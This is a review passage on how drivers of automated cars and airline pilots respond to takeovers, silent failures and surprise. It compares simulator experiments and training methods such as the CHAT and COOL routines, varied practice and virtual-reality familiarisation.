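The situation a driver faces after a takeover request may matter more than what she was doing before it. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had 38 drivers in a simulator respond to a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there, and to a stopped or crashed vehicle blocking the left-hand lane. Each driver met both hazards three times, once after doing nothing, once after holding a conversation and once after performing a spoken memory task.

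The researchers measured execution duration, the time from the driver's first input to clearing the hazard. When drivers had no other task, this averaged about 15.1 seconds for the pedestrian and 6.5 seconds less for the crashed vehicle. Drivers also braked harder and less evenly for the pedestrian. Neither the conversation nor the memory task significantly changed execution duration.

Azimi and colleagues conclude that the type of hazard is the main influence on how drivers take over. They reason that a driver can commit to a plan for a stationary crashed car, whereas she has to keep revising a plan for a moving pedestrian. But execution duration partly measures the hazard itself, because waiting for a pedestrian takes longer than steering round a crashed car, however skilful the driver is. The researchers also label the pedestrian as the first event and the crash as the second. If drivers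 always met them in that order, practice may account for some of the difference.

Surprisingly, the drivers rated the takeover as less mentally demanding and less frustrating after the memory task than after doing nothing, and they thought they had performed better. The sweat response, a sign of arousal, was also weaker in the drivers with a task. Azimi and colleagues suggest that passively watching the automation is a strain, and that a task can keep a driver alert. They add that the drivers may have neglected the task and watched the road, in which case the experiment did not distract them much. It would be worth finding out which explanation is right, because a supervising driver at Level 2 spends the whole trip watching the automation with no other task.

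### When no warning comes

A silent failure comes with no request for the driver to take over. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied how people notice one. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds, 17 of them with a UK driving licence, supervised a simulated car as it steered itself round a bend at about 29 km/h. A few seconds into each 15-second trial, the steering developed a constant error and the car began to drift, as it might if it followed the wrong line on the road. Participants had to notice the drift, pull a paddle behind the wheel to take control and keep the car on the road.

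Each person did this 192 times. The researchers varied the severity of the error so that, without intervention, the car would have left the road after about 2 to almost 20 seconds. In half the trials, participants also had to listen for particular letters in a stream of speech.

Instead of relying on reaction time, Mole and colleagues calculated how much time remained before the car would cross the edge of the road at the moment the driver took over. For each extra second a failure allowed, drivers took about 0.64 seconds longer to react and kept about 0.36 seconds as additional margin. The researchers' fitted averages for trials without the listening task give these values:

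| Time from failure to road edge | Average reaction time | Average margin left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 0.95 s | 1.05 s |
| 4 s | 2.23 s | 1.77 s |
| 7 s | 4.15 s | 2.85 s |

Drivers in the table reacted most slowly in the cases with the widest margins. If an examiner failed everyone who took more than two seconds to react, the average driver would fail in the safest case and pass in the most dangerous one.

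Participants always took over before they reached the edge of the road, but in nine trials (0.25 per cent) they still left it because they took over too late to steer back or steered badly. The listening task reduced the average margin by about 0.1 seconds. It also weakened the steering correction by about 12 per cent, even when takeovers were equally urgent.

The researchers estimate that about 61 per cent of the variation they expect in future takeovers comes from the same person responding differently from one trial to the next, and about 35 per cent from differences between people. The sample was small and young, so these shares are rough. If they are even approximately right, an employer who hires only the best safety operators will still have operators who are sometimes slow, and one successful simulator test is weak evidence of how someone will respond next time.

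Drivers left the road in nine of some 3,600 trials, but conditions were close to ideal. Mole and colleagues used their model to estimate the risk in other conditions, counting any takeover with less than half a second of margin as a departure. For a failure that allows two seconds, they predict that drivers would leave the road 1.3 per cent of the time, or 4.4 per cent with the listening task. They then added a delay of one second. Zhang and colleagues found that unpractised drivers were slower by roughly that much than drivers who had already experienced a takeover. With the delay, the model predicts that more than three-quarters of failures on a typical rural or motorway bend would end in a departure.

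That last figure comes from a model based on an empty road at 29 km/h, and nobody has observed it. It still shows how little time drivers have to spare. If a car stops steering on a bend of a British rural road at 60 mph, it crosses the lane edge in about 1.6 seconds, so a one-second delay uses up most of the driver's time to respond.

### The limits of watching the road

Makers and regulators often try to solve the takeover problem by keeping drivers attentive, for instance with a camera that sounds an alarm when they look away. The experiments give some support for this approach. In the study by Schnebelen and colleagues, drivers who avoided a collision afterwards placed more of the surrounding vehicles correctly on a diagram. In the nine-scenario experiment, drivers with better situation awareness looked back at the road and pressed the button sooner.

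But a camera of this kind would have classed almost everyone in the Leeds simulator as attentive. They had their hands on the wheel, little to look at except the road, and instructions to watch for a car drifting out of its lane. Some still took over too late to recover. The listening task left drivers' eyes free, so it would not have set off an alarm based on gaze, but it still reduced their margins and weakened their steering.

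Most of the collisions in Schnebelen and colleagues' study happened after drivers had responded, when they chose a manoeuvre that the traffic did not allow. An attention alarm, or training that only tells drivers to stay alert, may give them a few valuable extra seconds to choose a manoeuvre, but neither helps them choose well.

### What the experiments leave out

People who volunteer for a takeover experiment know that they will have to take over. Informed consent rules make this hard to avoid, and practice drives make it more obvious. The four experiments differ in how much they let participants learn.

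| Experiment | Drivers recruited | Test takeovers each | Event | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and colleagues (nine scenarios) | 57 | 9 | crash ahead | 7 s |
| Schnebelen and colleagues | 118 | 1 | stationary car, fast traffic alongside | 8 s |
| Azimi and colleagues | 38 | 6 | pedestrian or crashed vehicle | spoken request |
| Mole and colleagues | 20 | 192 | drift on a bend | none |

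Drivers who practise takeovers repeatedly in an experiment perform better than they would in a real one. Schnebelen and colleagues gave each driver only one critical event because research they cite found that repeated takeovers made collisions much less likely and reactions faster. In the Leeds experiment, every trial contained a failure, although some were too slight to need a response, and participants were well practised by the hundredth trial.

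Researchers repeat events because an experiment with only one event per driver needs many drivers. Suppose a team wanted to test whether some form of preparation reduced collisions from the 44 per cent in Schnebelen and colleagues' study to 30 per cent. With one event per driver, the team would need about 180 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few takeover experiments are close to that size.

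The automated phases, like the Dutch assessors' drives, were also too short to show how a regular user would behave. They lasted under ten seconds in Leeds, up to a minute in the nine-scenario experiment, and about six minutes, spent reading, in Schnebelen and colleagues' study.

Researchers also exclude some of the behaviour most relevant here. Liang and colleagues discarded 16 takeovers in which drivers took control too early or forgot to press the button for manual mode. Forgetting the button is a failed takeover, and it might be a serious one on a real road. Schnebelen and colleagues excluded five people, some for technical faults and others for improper manoeuvres, such as losing control, not responding or swerving into the emergency lane. In a real emergency, that lane might have been the best place to go. The exclusions are reasonable for comparing like with like, but they can remove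 improvised solutions from the data.

None of the four experiments tested a new kind of situation. Drivers know about stationary cars, crash scenes and pedestrians in the road, even if they meet them at a bad moment. The drift on the bend comes closest, because few people have felt a car steer itself gently off the road, but it stopped being new after a few trials. In the terms used earlier, the experiments cover events that are expected but badly timed and, at most, some that are known but rare.

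An experiment on the spilled paint would need a different design. Each driver could encounter the spill only once, and the practice drive could not hint that road markings might be wrong. The researchers would also have to decide how to score a driver who stopped on the hard shoulder, or who followed the smear for a while and then changed their mind. Counting collisions would not distinguish drivers who understood what was happening from those who happened to brake for another reason. The researchers would have to ask drivers afterwards what they thought they were looking at and when they changed their minds.

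## Experiments in training drivers for automated vehicles

Most drivers who crashed in Schnebelen and colleagues' simulator had responded to the warning but steered into a lane that was not clear. A lesson in looking before steering might have helped them. Shaw, Large and Burnett tested such a lesson at the University of Nottingham for the RAC Foundation, a British charity that studies motoring (*Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, 2020).

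### The CHAT routine

The lesson teaches drivers a routine called CHAT, for check, assess, take over. When the car issues a takeover request, the driver first checks herself, looks for hazards, and checks all her mirrors and her blind spot. She then assesses her position, the road, the situation and what she has to do next. She takes the controls only after that. Shaw and colleagues borrowed the idea of a fixed checklist from aviation, and hoped that drivers would learn to run through it automatically, as British learners do with "mirror, signal, manoeuvre".

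Drivers took the lesson alone, as a 15-minute slide presentation with recorded commentary. The first half explained the levels of automation, the limits of a Level 3 car and the driver's remaining responsibilities. Shaw and colleagues included this background because people can recall a bare checklist quickly but have trouble adapting it if they don't know what each step is for. The second half introduced the routine and showed a takeover scene from above. Trainees imagined driving the blue car in the middle and worked out what they would need to check. An expert commentary then pointed out the vehicles ahead, behind and in the blind spot.

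A comparison group spent the same 15 minutes reading a user manual, which the researchers based on Tesla's and updated for a Level 3 car. If anything, this overstates how well manuals prepare drivers, because many owners never read theirs. But the groups differed in what they learned, how they learned it and whether they rehearsed a takeover scene, so the experiment cannot show which part of the lesson made the difference.

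The researchers recruited 25 people, mostly university staff and postgraduates, and discarded the data of one who admitted to playing with the simulator. That left 11 drivers in the CHAT group and 13 in the manual group. Everyone first practised on an empty road for about five minutes, including a takeover. In the test, they joined a busy dual carriageway and let the car drive for about ten minutes while they used the phones, laptops and books they had brought. The car then gave them about a minute's notice, ending in a ten-second countdown. After the countdown, they had to move into the left-hand lane and leave at the next exit.

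| Average per driver, except the last row | CHAT group | Manual group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirror checks while the car drove | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Mirror checks between the request and manual driving | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Time from the request to the first glance at the road or mirrors | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Further time before the last glance at the phone, book or laptop | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |
| Drivers who noticed a tailgating car | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |

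The CHAT drivers averaged 47 mirror checks in total, compared with 16.8 for the manual group. While the car was driving, the CHAT drivers checked their mirrors about every 16 seconds and the manual group about every 38 seconds.

The tailgating car appeared just as the request came and stayed close behind, visible in the mirrors, until the driver resumed control. Only four of the 13 drivers in the manual group looked in the rear-view mirror during that time, and one of them did not notice the car. The manual group had time to look, since on average they had finished with their phones and books after 32.5 seconds, which left almost half a minute. However, some of the difference in timing may have had another cause, because five CHAT drivers and three in the manual group were not busy with anything when the request came.

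The groups trusted the automation about equally before the lesson. After an uneventful drive, the manual group trusted it more and was keener to use it, while the CHAT group's ratings had not changed. The CHAT drivers felt more pressed for time. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their own awareness of the situation, even though most of the manual group had, without knowing it, missed a car close behind them.

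Shaw and colleagues found no difference in how well the groups drove in the ten seconds after taking over. The groups kept their lane equally well, made similar steering corrections and came equally close to other vehicles. The researchers point out that the lesson did not teach vehicle control, and that the surrounding traffic varied from driver to driver, so there was no single correct manoeuvre to use for comparison. The groups were also too small for a firm conclusion. With 11 and 13 people, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large, so this one could have missed a smaller improvement or decline in driving.

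The CHAT drivers did wait longer before changing lanes, 4.3 seconds after their final confirming mirror check compared with 2.2 seconds in the manual group. Shaw and colleagues interpret this as caution. It could also be a weakness, because a gap in traffic may close within four seconds. However, the CHAT drivers also checked their mirrors more often during the manoeuvre.

### From mirrors to spilled paint

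Training is useful on the road only if it transfers, meaning that people carry it over to situations they did not train for. Psychologists call this near transfer if the new situation resembles the training and far transfer if it does not. The extra mirror checks are about as near as transfer can be, because the lesson told people to check their mirrors and they did so soon afterwards, while cameras recorded them.

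Noticing the tailgater is better evidence, because nobody had told the drivers to expect it and the purpose of checking mirrors is to see hazards. But this is still near transfer, because the lesson had shown them a takeover scene with a vehicle behind. A driver who checked her mirrors several times during that minute could also hardly have missed the car.

Far transfer would mean coping with something like the spilled white paint, which the driver could not discover by checking her mirrors. She could carry out the "check" steps perfectly and still see the cars ahead following what looks like a lane marking. She would then have to rely on "assess the situation", which is a reminder to think, but she could not learn from it that the cars ahead are wrong.

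The routine also takes time. The CHAT drivers took 7.3 seconds on average to first look up, which would have left them 0.7 seconds before the crash in Schnebelen and colleagues' experiment. They would surely look up faster for an urgent alarm, but Shaw and colleagues tested only a planned handover, so it is unclear whether a driver can complete the routine in eight seconds. In a silent failure on a bend, a driver may have less than two seconds, so she should take the wheel first and check her mirrors afterwards. A CHAT course would need to teach this exception too.

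Another problem is that the lesson tells Level 3 drivers to keep track of the traffic and the route while the car drives, which is more than SAE International asks of them. Checking a mirror every 16 seconds makes it hard to read, so drivers may do it in an experiment but stop after a few days of commuting.

### A week of commutes

The Nottingham team already had some reason to expect this. In *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?* (Burnett, Large and Salanitri, 2019), 49 experienced drivers made the same simulated commute on five consecutive days, in a car that drove itself along a dual carriageway for part of the way. They brought along activities they would want to do on such a journey. The researchers also tried different displays meant to keep drivers informed during automation and help them regain awareness at the handover (Large, Burnett and colleagues, *A Longitudinal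 Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*). Drivers trusted the car from the start and turned to their own activities.

Shaw and colleagues report that on the first day, drivers swerved and varied their speed in the ten seconds after they took over. They were steadier by the second drive and generally improved over the week, but they put less and less effort into finding out what was around them. When the car told them to prepare to drive, they tended to glance at the road and then go back to what they were doing, for longer each day. ITS International, a trade magazine, reported that the share of drivers who looked away from the road during automated driving rose from 70 per cent on the first day to 80 per cent on the last.

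These trends make sense if people learn from the consequences of their actions. When a driver turns the wheel too sharply, the car swerves and she corrects it, so she gets feedback on her steering at every takeover. When she skips a mirror check, usually nothing happens. Suppose a skipped check leads to a scare once in 200 takeovers. A driver who takes over once a day and never checks has a 97.5 per cent chance (0.995⁵) of getting through a five-day working week without a scare. Skipping the checks will have saved her some effort each time, and the lack of consequences will have made them seem less necessary.

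Shaw and colleagues believe that the drivers neglected their responsibilities because they did not understand them. That is possible, but the researchers had given the drivers specific instructions before they drove. The drivers may instead have noticed, correctly, that these planned handovers were easy and that nothing bad happened when they kept reading. Owners of a reliable car would learn the same thing over months of use, and would be more convinced of it.

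Experience can therefore teach drivers much of the steering, at least if they take over every day. It cannot be relied on to teach checking, and the instructions given at the start of the week did not prevent the decline in checking. The CHAT lesson is more thorough and its effects might last longer, but Shaw and colleagues tested it on a single drive, before any such decline could set in. An obvious next step would be to repeat the week of commutes with CHAT-trained drivers. The team itself planned to build the routine into the car's display, which would prompt drivers at each takeover so that they do not have to remember it.

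### An hour in virtual reality

A driver's first takeover is especially important because the next may not come for months. In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020) studied whether a dealer or rental company could prepare people for it in about an hour. They divided 84 people (average age 24) into four equal groups. One group had no preparation, and another read explanations and watched videos of takeovers. The other two received the same material in a virtual-reality headset and also practised takeovers in it, one with a game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals.

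All four groups then drove a simulator while watching a nature documentary. Each of the three rounds included an urgent takeover for a blocked lane, a routine takeover for a motorway exit and a chance to hand control back to the car. Drivers had ten seconds to respond to each takeover request.

| Preparation | Average time to first urgent takeover | Score on a knowledge test |
| --- | --- | --- |
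| None | 4.63 s | 31.7% |
| Text and video | 3.72 s | 46.1% |
| Virtual reality, game controller | 2.94 s | 63.0% |
| Virtual reality, wheel and pedals | 2.83 s | 65.8% |

The wheel-and-pedals group took control 1.8 seconds sooner than the unprepared drivers, a difference of 55 metres at 110 km/h. Earlier takeover experiments showed that a quick response is not necessarily a good one. But this group also held its lane more steadily than the other three after the first urgent takeover, so realistic controls may help people practise the physical movements. The type of preparation had no overall effect on how close drivers came to a collision.

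By the second round, the groups no longer differed significantly in takeover time, and by the third the unprepared drivers had caught up. An hour of preparation thus helped about as much as one or two takeovers in the simulator. Preparation may matter more on the road, because the experiment's takeovers all came within a single session. If we again assume five unplanned takeovers a year, a driver's third would come about five months after her first. A cheaper alternative might be to give every new owner two or three supervised takeovers in a simulator, though the experiment did not test whether the benefit would last.

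The paper was a preprint, and its statistics for the first urgent takeover are consistent with 72 drivers, although it mentions missing data for only three of the 84. The researchers also acknowledge that participants expected failures. The preparation would be hard for dealers to use just before handing over a car, because 43 per cent of the wheel-and-pedals group reported moderate or severe disorientation and 38 per cent reported dizziness.

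Practice seems to affect trust as well as speed. Reported trust stayed much the same in the two virtual-reality groups but rose from the first round to the third in the other two. Ebnali and colleagues take the steady ratings as a sign that practice had given people a more accurate idea of the system. They cite two earlier experiments. In a 2016 experiment by Payre, Cestac and Delhomme, practice trials reduced the harm done by excessive trust. In a 2017 experiment by Payre and colleagues, drivers trained only with text and video glanced at the road more often. Ebnali and colleagues call that distrustful behaviour, whereas in the Nottingham experiment frequent glances were the main sign of success.

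The right interpretation depends on the car's level of automation. A Level 2 driver is supposed to keep looking at the road, but a Level 3 driver who does so may be sensibly careful, or may not have understood that the system will alert her when she needs to take over. Researchers cannot tell which from the number of glances alone, so they have to find out what she noticed and what she thought her job was. Shaw and colleagues used the tailgating car to check at least what drivers noticed.

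Studies also disagree about whether a description is enough. Ebnali and colleagues cite an experiment by Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems in which describing takeovers in advance helped people more at their first takeover than prior experience did. In an experiment by Boelhouwer and colleagues, written information about the system did not help drivers decide whether they needed to take over. Ebnali and colleagues attribute such conflicts to differences in the courses, the test drives and the measures. The tasks also differ, because someone who has read what a takeover request sounds like can respond to the sound, but without a request she has to recognise for herself that she needs to take over.

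### Fog without a warning

Rodak, Pełka and Kruszewski (2024), in *Automated Driving Systems*, tested that harder task at the Motor Transport Institute in Warsaw. They divided 81 drivers into three groups of 27 and taught each group the same content in a different way. One group practised in a simulator, one took an e-learning course with partly interactive video, and one read a one-page manual. In the test, everyone drove on a simulated motorway at about 100 km/h. The car twice issued a takeover request because of a crash ahead. Later, fog came down, but the car issued no request. All three kinds of training had advised drivers to take control in bad weather.

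In the fog, 21 of the 81 drivers took over. Ten of them had taken the e-learning course, nine had practised in the simulator and two had read the manual. Both longer forms of training were clearly better than the manual. The difference between nine and ten is too small to favour either one, and with groups of this size, either could be better than the other by 20 percentage points. The comparison would still be useful to a licensing authority, because e-learning costs far less than simulator time and does not make people sick.

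The more important result is that 60 drivers did nothing, even though they had been told what to do earlier in the same session. One possible reason is that the car had already sounded an alarm both times the driver needed to take over before the fog arrived, so drivers had good reason to expect another alarm. That experience may have overridden the lesson, as experience seems to have done in the week of commutes. If so, each takeover request that works properly makes a driver slightly less likely to act without one.

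The drivers who waited may not have been wrong to do so. Rodak and colleagues classify the simulated system as Level 4, yet it would have driven into the crash if nobody had taken over, which a Level 4 system must not do. In the fog, it relied on the driver to notice its limits unaided, which is closer to a Level 2 driver's duty. Someone who had learned the SAE levels accurately and believed the system was Level 4 could reasonably have left the car to deal with the fog. Training can only work if the car's behaviour matches the role that the course describes.

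When takeovers followed a request, the simulator group reacted faster than the manual group. But that group had also spent more time in the simulator, so some of its advantage may come from knowing the equipment. Across all drivers, the average reaction time fell from 3.76 seconds at the first request to 2.66 seconds at the last. As in the virtual-reality experiment, people learned quickly from the test drive itself.

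Drivers' opinions of their training were a poor guide to what they had learned. Asked to rate on a seven-point scale how far the training had met their expectations, the simulator group averaged 5.81, the e-learning group 5.70 and the manual group 5.56. The manual group was almost as satisfied as the others, although 25 of its 27 members failed to take over in the fog. The Nottingham researchers also found no significant difference between their groups' ratings of the lesson and the manual. A provider that judges its course by feedback forms could therefore fail to notice that the course is ineffective.

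### Choosing what to teach

In *Challenges for automated vehicle driver training*, Merriman, Plant and colleagues at the University of Southampton examined what a course should contain. They started with 68 papers on training for ordinary cars and sorted the content into eight themes: mental models (a driver's understanding of how something works), situation awareness, the ability to spot hazards and judge risks, attention and memory, procedural skills, workload, how fast a driver processes information, and personality and attitudes. They then looked for the same themes in research on training for automated vehicles and added a ninth, trust. They recommend that a course cover all nine, together with manual driving.

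The researchers searched in October 2019 and found only ten papers on automated vehicles. Following up references brought the total to 26. None dealt with Level 4, and the researchers kept studies of Level 1 systems to have enough material. The themes also come from what driving courses already teach, so the list is useful for checking whether a new course has left out something familiar, such as hazard perception. It is less useful for identifying needs that ordinary driving courses never had to meet, and it has no separate theme for recognising that one's understanding of a situation is wrong.

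Of the items on the list, the CHAT lesson mainly covers situation awareness, mental models and a procedure. The virtual-reality tour covers procedures, mental models and trust. Both leave out much of the list, but a course covering all of it would take far longer than 15 minutes or an hour, and few drivers would volunteer for it. Merriman and colleagues note that most people in Britain pass their driving test at 17 or 18 and rarely take any training after that.

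One way to shorten a course is to teach fewer facts about the system. *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022), cited by Rodak and colleagues, compares training that lists the limits of driver assistance systems with training that stresses the driver's responsibility. Stressing responsibility is appealing for unforeseen events, such as spilled paint, because no list can include them all. But a driver who knows she is responsible still has to recognise when to act, and most of the Warsaw drivers did not act in fog even though their training had mentioned it.

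### Testing later, with something new

To find out whether training prepares drivers for the unexpected, researchers would have to test them after a realistic delay, using an event the course had not mentioned. If drivers take over five times a year, a realistic delay would be about ten weeks. The drivers should not know which journey contains the event. A comparison group should spend as long in the simulator as the trained group, so that the trained drivers do not do better merely because they know the equipment. Such a trial would be expensive. If a third of drivers responded correctly without the new course and the researchers hoped to raise this to a half, they would need about 136 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If a quarter failed to return after ten weeks, they would have to recruit about 180 per group.

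The trials described here used much shorter delays. The longest was one day between commutes, after which drivers still had some of the steadiness they had gained the day before. Drivers had also practised the events, read about them or seen them in a lesson, or at least knew them from ordinary driving.

| Trial | Training | Test | Delay | Was the event new? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnett and colleagues | Instructions, then daily repetition | The same planned takeover each day | One day | No |
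| Shaw and colleagues | CHAT lesson or user manual | Planned takeover with a tailgating car | Same session | Partly: no warning of the tailgater, but the lesson had shown a vehicle behind |
| Ebnali and colleagues | Video, virtual reality or nothing | Urgent and routine takeovers, handing control back | Same session, with an optional 30-minute break | No: same types of transition as in the training |
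| Rodak and colleagues, first test | Simulator, e-learning or one-page manual | Crash ahead, with a request | Same session | No: a familiar hazard |
| Rodak and colleagues, second test | The same | Fog, without a request | Same session | Partly: no alarm, but the training had covered bad weather |

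## How aviation trains pilots for surprise, and what its experiments found

None of the driver-training trials tested people on a completely new event. Aviation researchers have come closer by training pilots on one set of failures and then surprising them with a combination of failures they had never practised. Airline pilots were also supervising automation decades before drivers were.

ACT ARC's *Manual Recovery From Unintended Autoflight States*, a recommendation from a committee that advises the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), refers to many cases in which automation took an aircraft on a path its pilots did not want. Kathy Abbott, a human-factors adviser at the FAA, warned in a Flight Safety Foundation article that pilots who focus on managing the automation have less attention for where the aircraft is going. A Level 2 driver who studies the dashboard to find out what the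 car is doing has the same difficulty.

Regulators worry most about accidents in which the crew lose control in flight. Bürki-Cohen reports in *Technical Challenges of Upset Recovery Training* that these had become the leading type of fatal aeroplane accident. An upset is an unintended departure from normal flight, such as a bank of more than 45 degrees. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover.

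Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* recalls that for many years airline pilots practised only the approach to a stall, because their simulators could not reproduce a real one. According to another Flight Safety Foundation report, an instructor told a conference that pilots practised this at 5,000 to 10,000 feet, whereas the stalls in recent accidents had happened at quite different altitudes. The training also failed to emphasise that startled pilots tend to pull the nose up, which makes a stall worse. Pilots can often guess what is coming in a simulator session from the pattern of the exercises, according to Inside Science, so they may perform well partly because they guessed correctly.

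### What regulators require

After several prominent accidents, including the loss of Air France Flight 447, authorities introduced requirements for upset training. In the United States, Congress directed the FAA to complete a rule on crew training, which became *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013). The binding requirements for airlines are in Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training with Change 1* (2015) adds guidance on how to train and test pilots for impending and full stalls.

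US simulator training must include flying without the autopilot or automatic throttle, slow flight, impending and full stalls, upset recovery, and malfunctions such as faulty airspeed readings, according to the trade magazine Twin & Turbine. Some of the training must use scenarios. Airlines had to upgrade their simulators with data on how each aircraft behaves in a stall, which cost several million dollars across their fleets, according to Aero Crew News' *Stall Recognition and Extended Envelope Training for Pilots*.

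Pilots repeat simulator training throughout their careers. *Training*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), says that sessions are traditionally annual but that many airlines are moving to nine-month cycles. Over a 30-year career, a nine-month cycle means 40 sessions instead of 30.

European rules include surprise and startle in three kinds of airline training, according to *Startle Effect Management*, a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for the European regulator, EASA. These are upset training; crew resource management, which covers leadership, communication and teamwork; and evidence-based training, which organises lessons around a set of competencies that pilots need in many situations. A 2013 manual on evidence-based training from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, recommends "variations in the types of scenario,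 times of occurrences and types of occurrence".

NLR noted that EU rules already covered surprise and startle, but that knowledge of how to train pilots to manage them was limited. Most of the relevant experiments come from a small group of Dutch researchers.

### The same stall, expected and unexpected

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues measured how much surprise affects a skill pilots have just practised. Twenty airline pilots received a briefing on stall recovery and practised recovering from eight upsets and stalls in a simulator. Each then flew the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not. The researchers varied which came first.

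The experimenters told the pilot that the expected stall would happen at a landmark. For the unexpected one, they claimed that the session had moved on to illusions of orientation. Just before the stall, they asked the pilot to rate any sickness on a scale mounted low in the cockpit, which took the pilot's eyes off the instruments. A simulated tailwind then cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

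The researchers checked four steps from the FAA's recovery procedure.

| Step | Pilots who met it when expecting the stall | Pilots who met it when surprised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down promptly and long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

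Pilots completed an average of 2.3 recovery steps when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they did not. Fourteen did worse when surprised, and none did better. Pilots also took 4.1 seconds to respond when surprised, instead of 2.0, and lost 186 feet more altitude.

Surprise worsened the pilots' technique, but every pilot recovered and none came near a critical safety limit. Some of the delay came from looking at the sickness scale, as Landman and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of surprise. This matters less for a comparison with Level 3 driving, because a driver who is reading when the takeover request comes is also looking away.

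The pilots had not fully mastered the procedure even when they expected the stall, and the researchers could not rule out that more thorough training would make their performance resistant to surprise. Even so, the result shows that a test which announces the stall can overstate how well pilots will respond to an unexpected one. When they expected the stall, 80 per cent of these pilots began the procedure correctly, but only 30 per cent did so when it was unexpected.

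### Practice that varies

If predictable practice produces skills that fail under surprise, less predictable practice might help. Van Oorschot (2017), whose supervisors included Landman, describes a test of this idea at Delft in *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*. Twenty-one airline pilots took part, and the team's later analysis covers 20 of them, in two groups of ten.

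Both groups spent about half an hour flying an unfamiliar model of a light twin-propeller aircraft. They practised 14 short runs, each with an engine failure or a jammed rudder. The predictable group knew in advance what would fail and repeated the same kind of run several times before moving on. For the varied group, the researchers mixed the failures and changed the timing, the wind and the side that failed. Before the first run of each pair, they told these pilots only that something would go wrong, and afterwards they explained what had gone wrong and how to respond.

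In the main test, at a new airport, the right engine began to lose power gradually while the aircraft was still accelerating along the runway. Later, the rudder lost four-fifths of its effect. The pilots had practised similar failures separately but never together, and had never had to land with them.

Landing was the difficult part. When one engine produces more thrust than the other, the aircraft turns and rolls towards the weaker side, and the pilot uses the control surfaces to counter this. The control surfaces work less well as the aircraft slows, and below about 80 knots they can no longer compensate. A pilot who then adds power on the good engine makes the roll worse. The solution is to land faster than usual, or to approach steeply with little power.

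Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway. In the predictable group, two of the ten landed on the runway, four lost control in the air, and four came down elsewhere. Three pilots in the predictable group had responded to the loss of roll control by adding power.

If the type of practice made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one in 180 such experiments. But each group had only ten pilots, so the true benefit could be anywhere from about 27 to 86 percentage points.

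The experiment also tested a surprise unrelated to the practice, an airspeed indicator that gradually began to read too low. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify this fault and the predictable group 136 seconds, but the difference was not significant. Varied practice thus helped pilots with a new problem that depended on the principles they had practised, but did not clearly make them better at handling surprises in general. Similarly, a driver who had practised many kinds of lane closure might cope better with an unusual one, but there is little reason to expect her to recognise a paint spill.

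Varied practice had only small drawbacks. The pilots who did it took longer to identify failures while practising, and three of them lost roll control. The result remained significant when the researchers excluded those three. The groups spent about the same time flying and enjoyed the session equally.

The researchers changed several features of the practice at once, so the experiment can't show whether the surprise, the variety or the mixed order mattered most. They also moved three pilots between groups to balance experience. The test came soon after practice, so it can't show whether the benefit would last until an airline pilot's next training session.

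### Calm down, observe, outline, lead

Another approach is to teach a routine for use in any surprise. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested one called COOL, which has four steps:

- *Calm down*: take a deep breath, sit upright and relax the shoulders and hands.
- *Observe*: call out the basic instrument readings and what the aircraft is doing.
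- *Outline*: form an explanation of the problem, or at least describe how the aircraft is behaving.
- *Lead*: make a plan and carry it out.

The first two steps are meant to help pilots change a wrong frame before they commit to an explanation. Twelve airline pilots learned the routine, and another twelve practised the same scenarios without it. Both groups had a briefing on surprise and startle, so the comparison group knew roughly what to expect.

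Each pilot then flew four test scenarios alone. In one, the flaps extended on only one side of the aircraft. In another, cargo broke loose at take-off and slid to the back, pitching the nose up violently. The other two involved a faulty airspeed reading and a false stall alarm after a bird strike. The researchers scored the pilots on whether they kept control of the aircraft at first, found the cause and made safe decisions afterwards.

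| Average share of criteria met | COOL group | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Finding the cause | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The COOL group made significantly better decisions. After the cargo moved, for example, five of the 11 pilots who could be compared flew higher than instructed to give themselves more room, against one of 11 in the other group. Nobody in either group worked out that the cargo had moved. People can sometimes choose a safer course without understanding what has gone wrong, as a driver does when she slows down because the traffic ahead is moving strangely.

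The routine made the first few seconds worse. When the flaps failed on one side, all 12 comparison pilots kept the bank angle within 40 degrees, but only eight of the COOL group did. After the cargo moved, five of the eight COOL pilots whose recordings the researchers could check began calling out readings before they had recovered the aircraft. One took a deep breath and began reading out the instruments while the aircraft was stalling.

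The researchers had told the pilots that flying the aircraft always came first. They suggest that people in an experiment may be unusually eager to use a routine they have just learned, and that adding "Fly" as the first step might help. The pilots reported no less anxiety than the comparison group, although they generally found the routine useful.

For drivers, this strengthens the case for teaching an emergency exception to CHAT, the check-assess-take-over routine.

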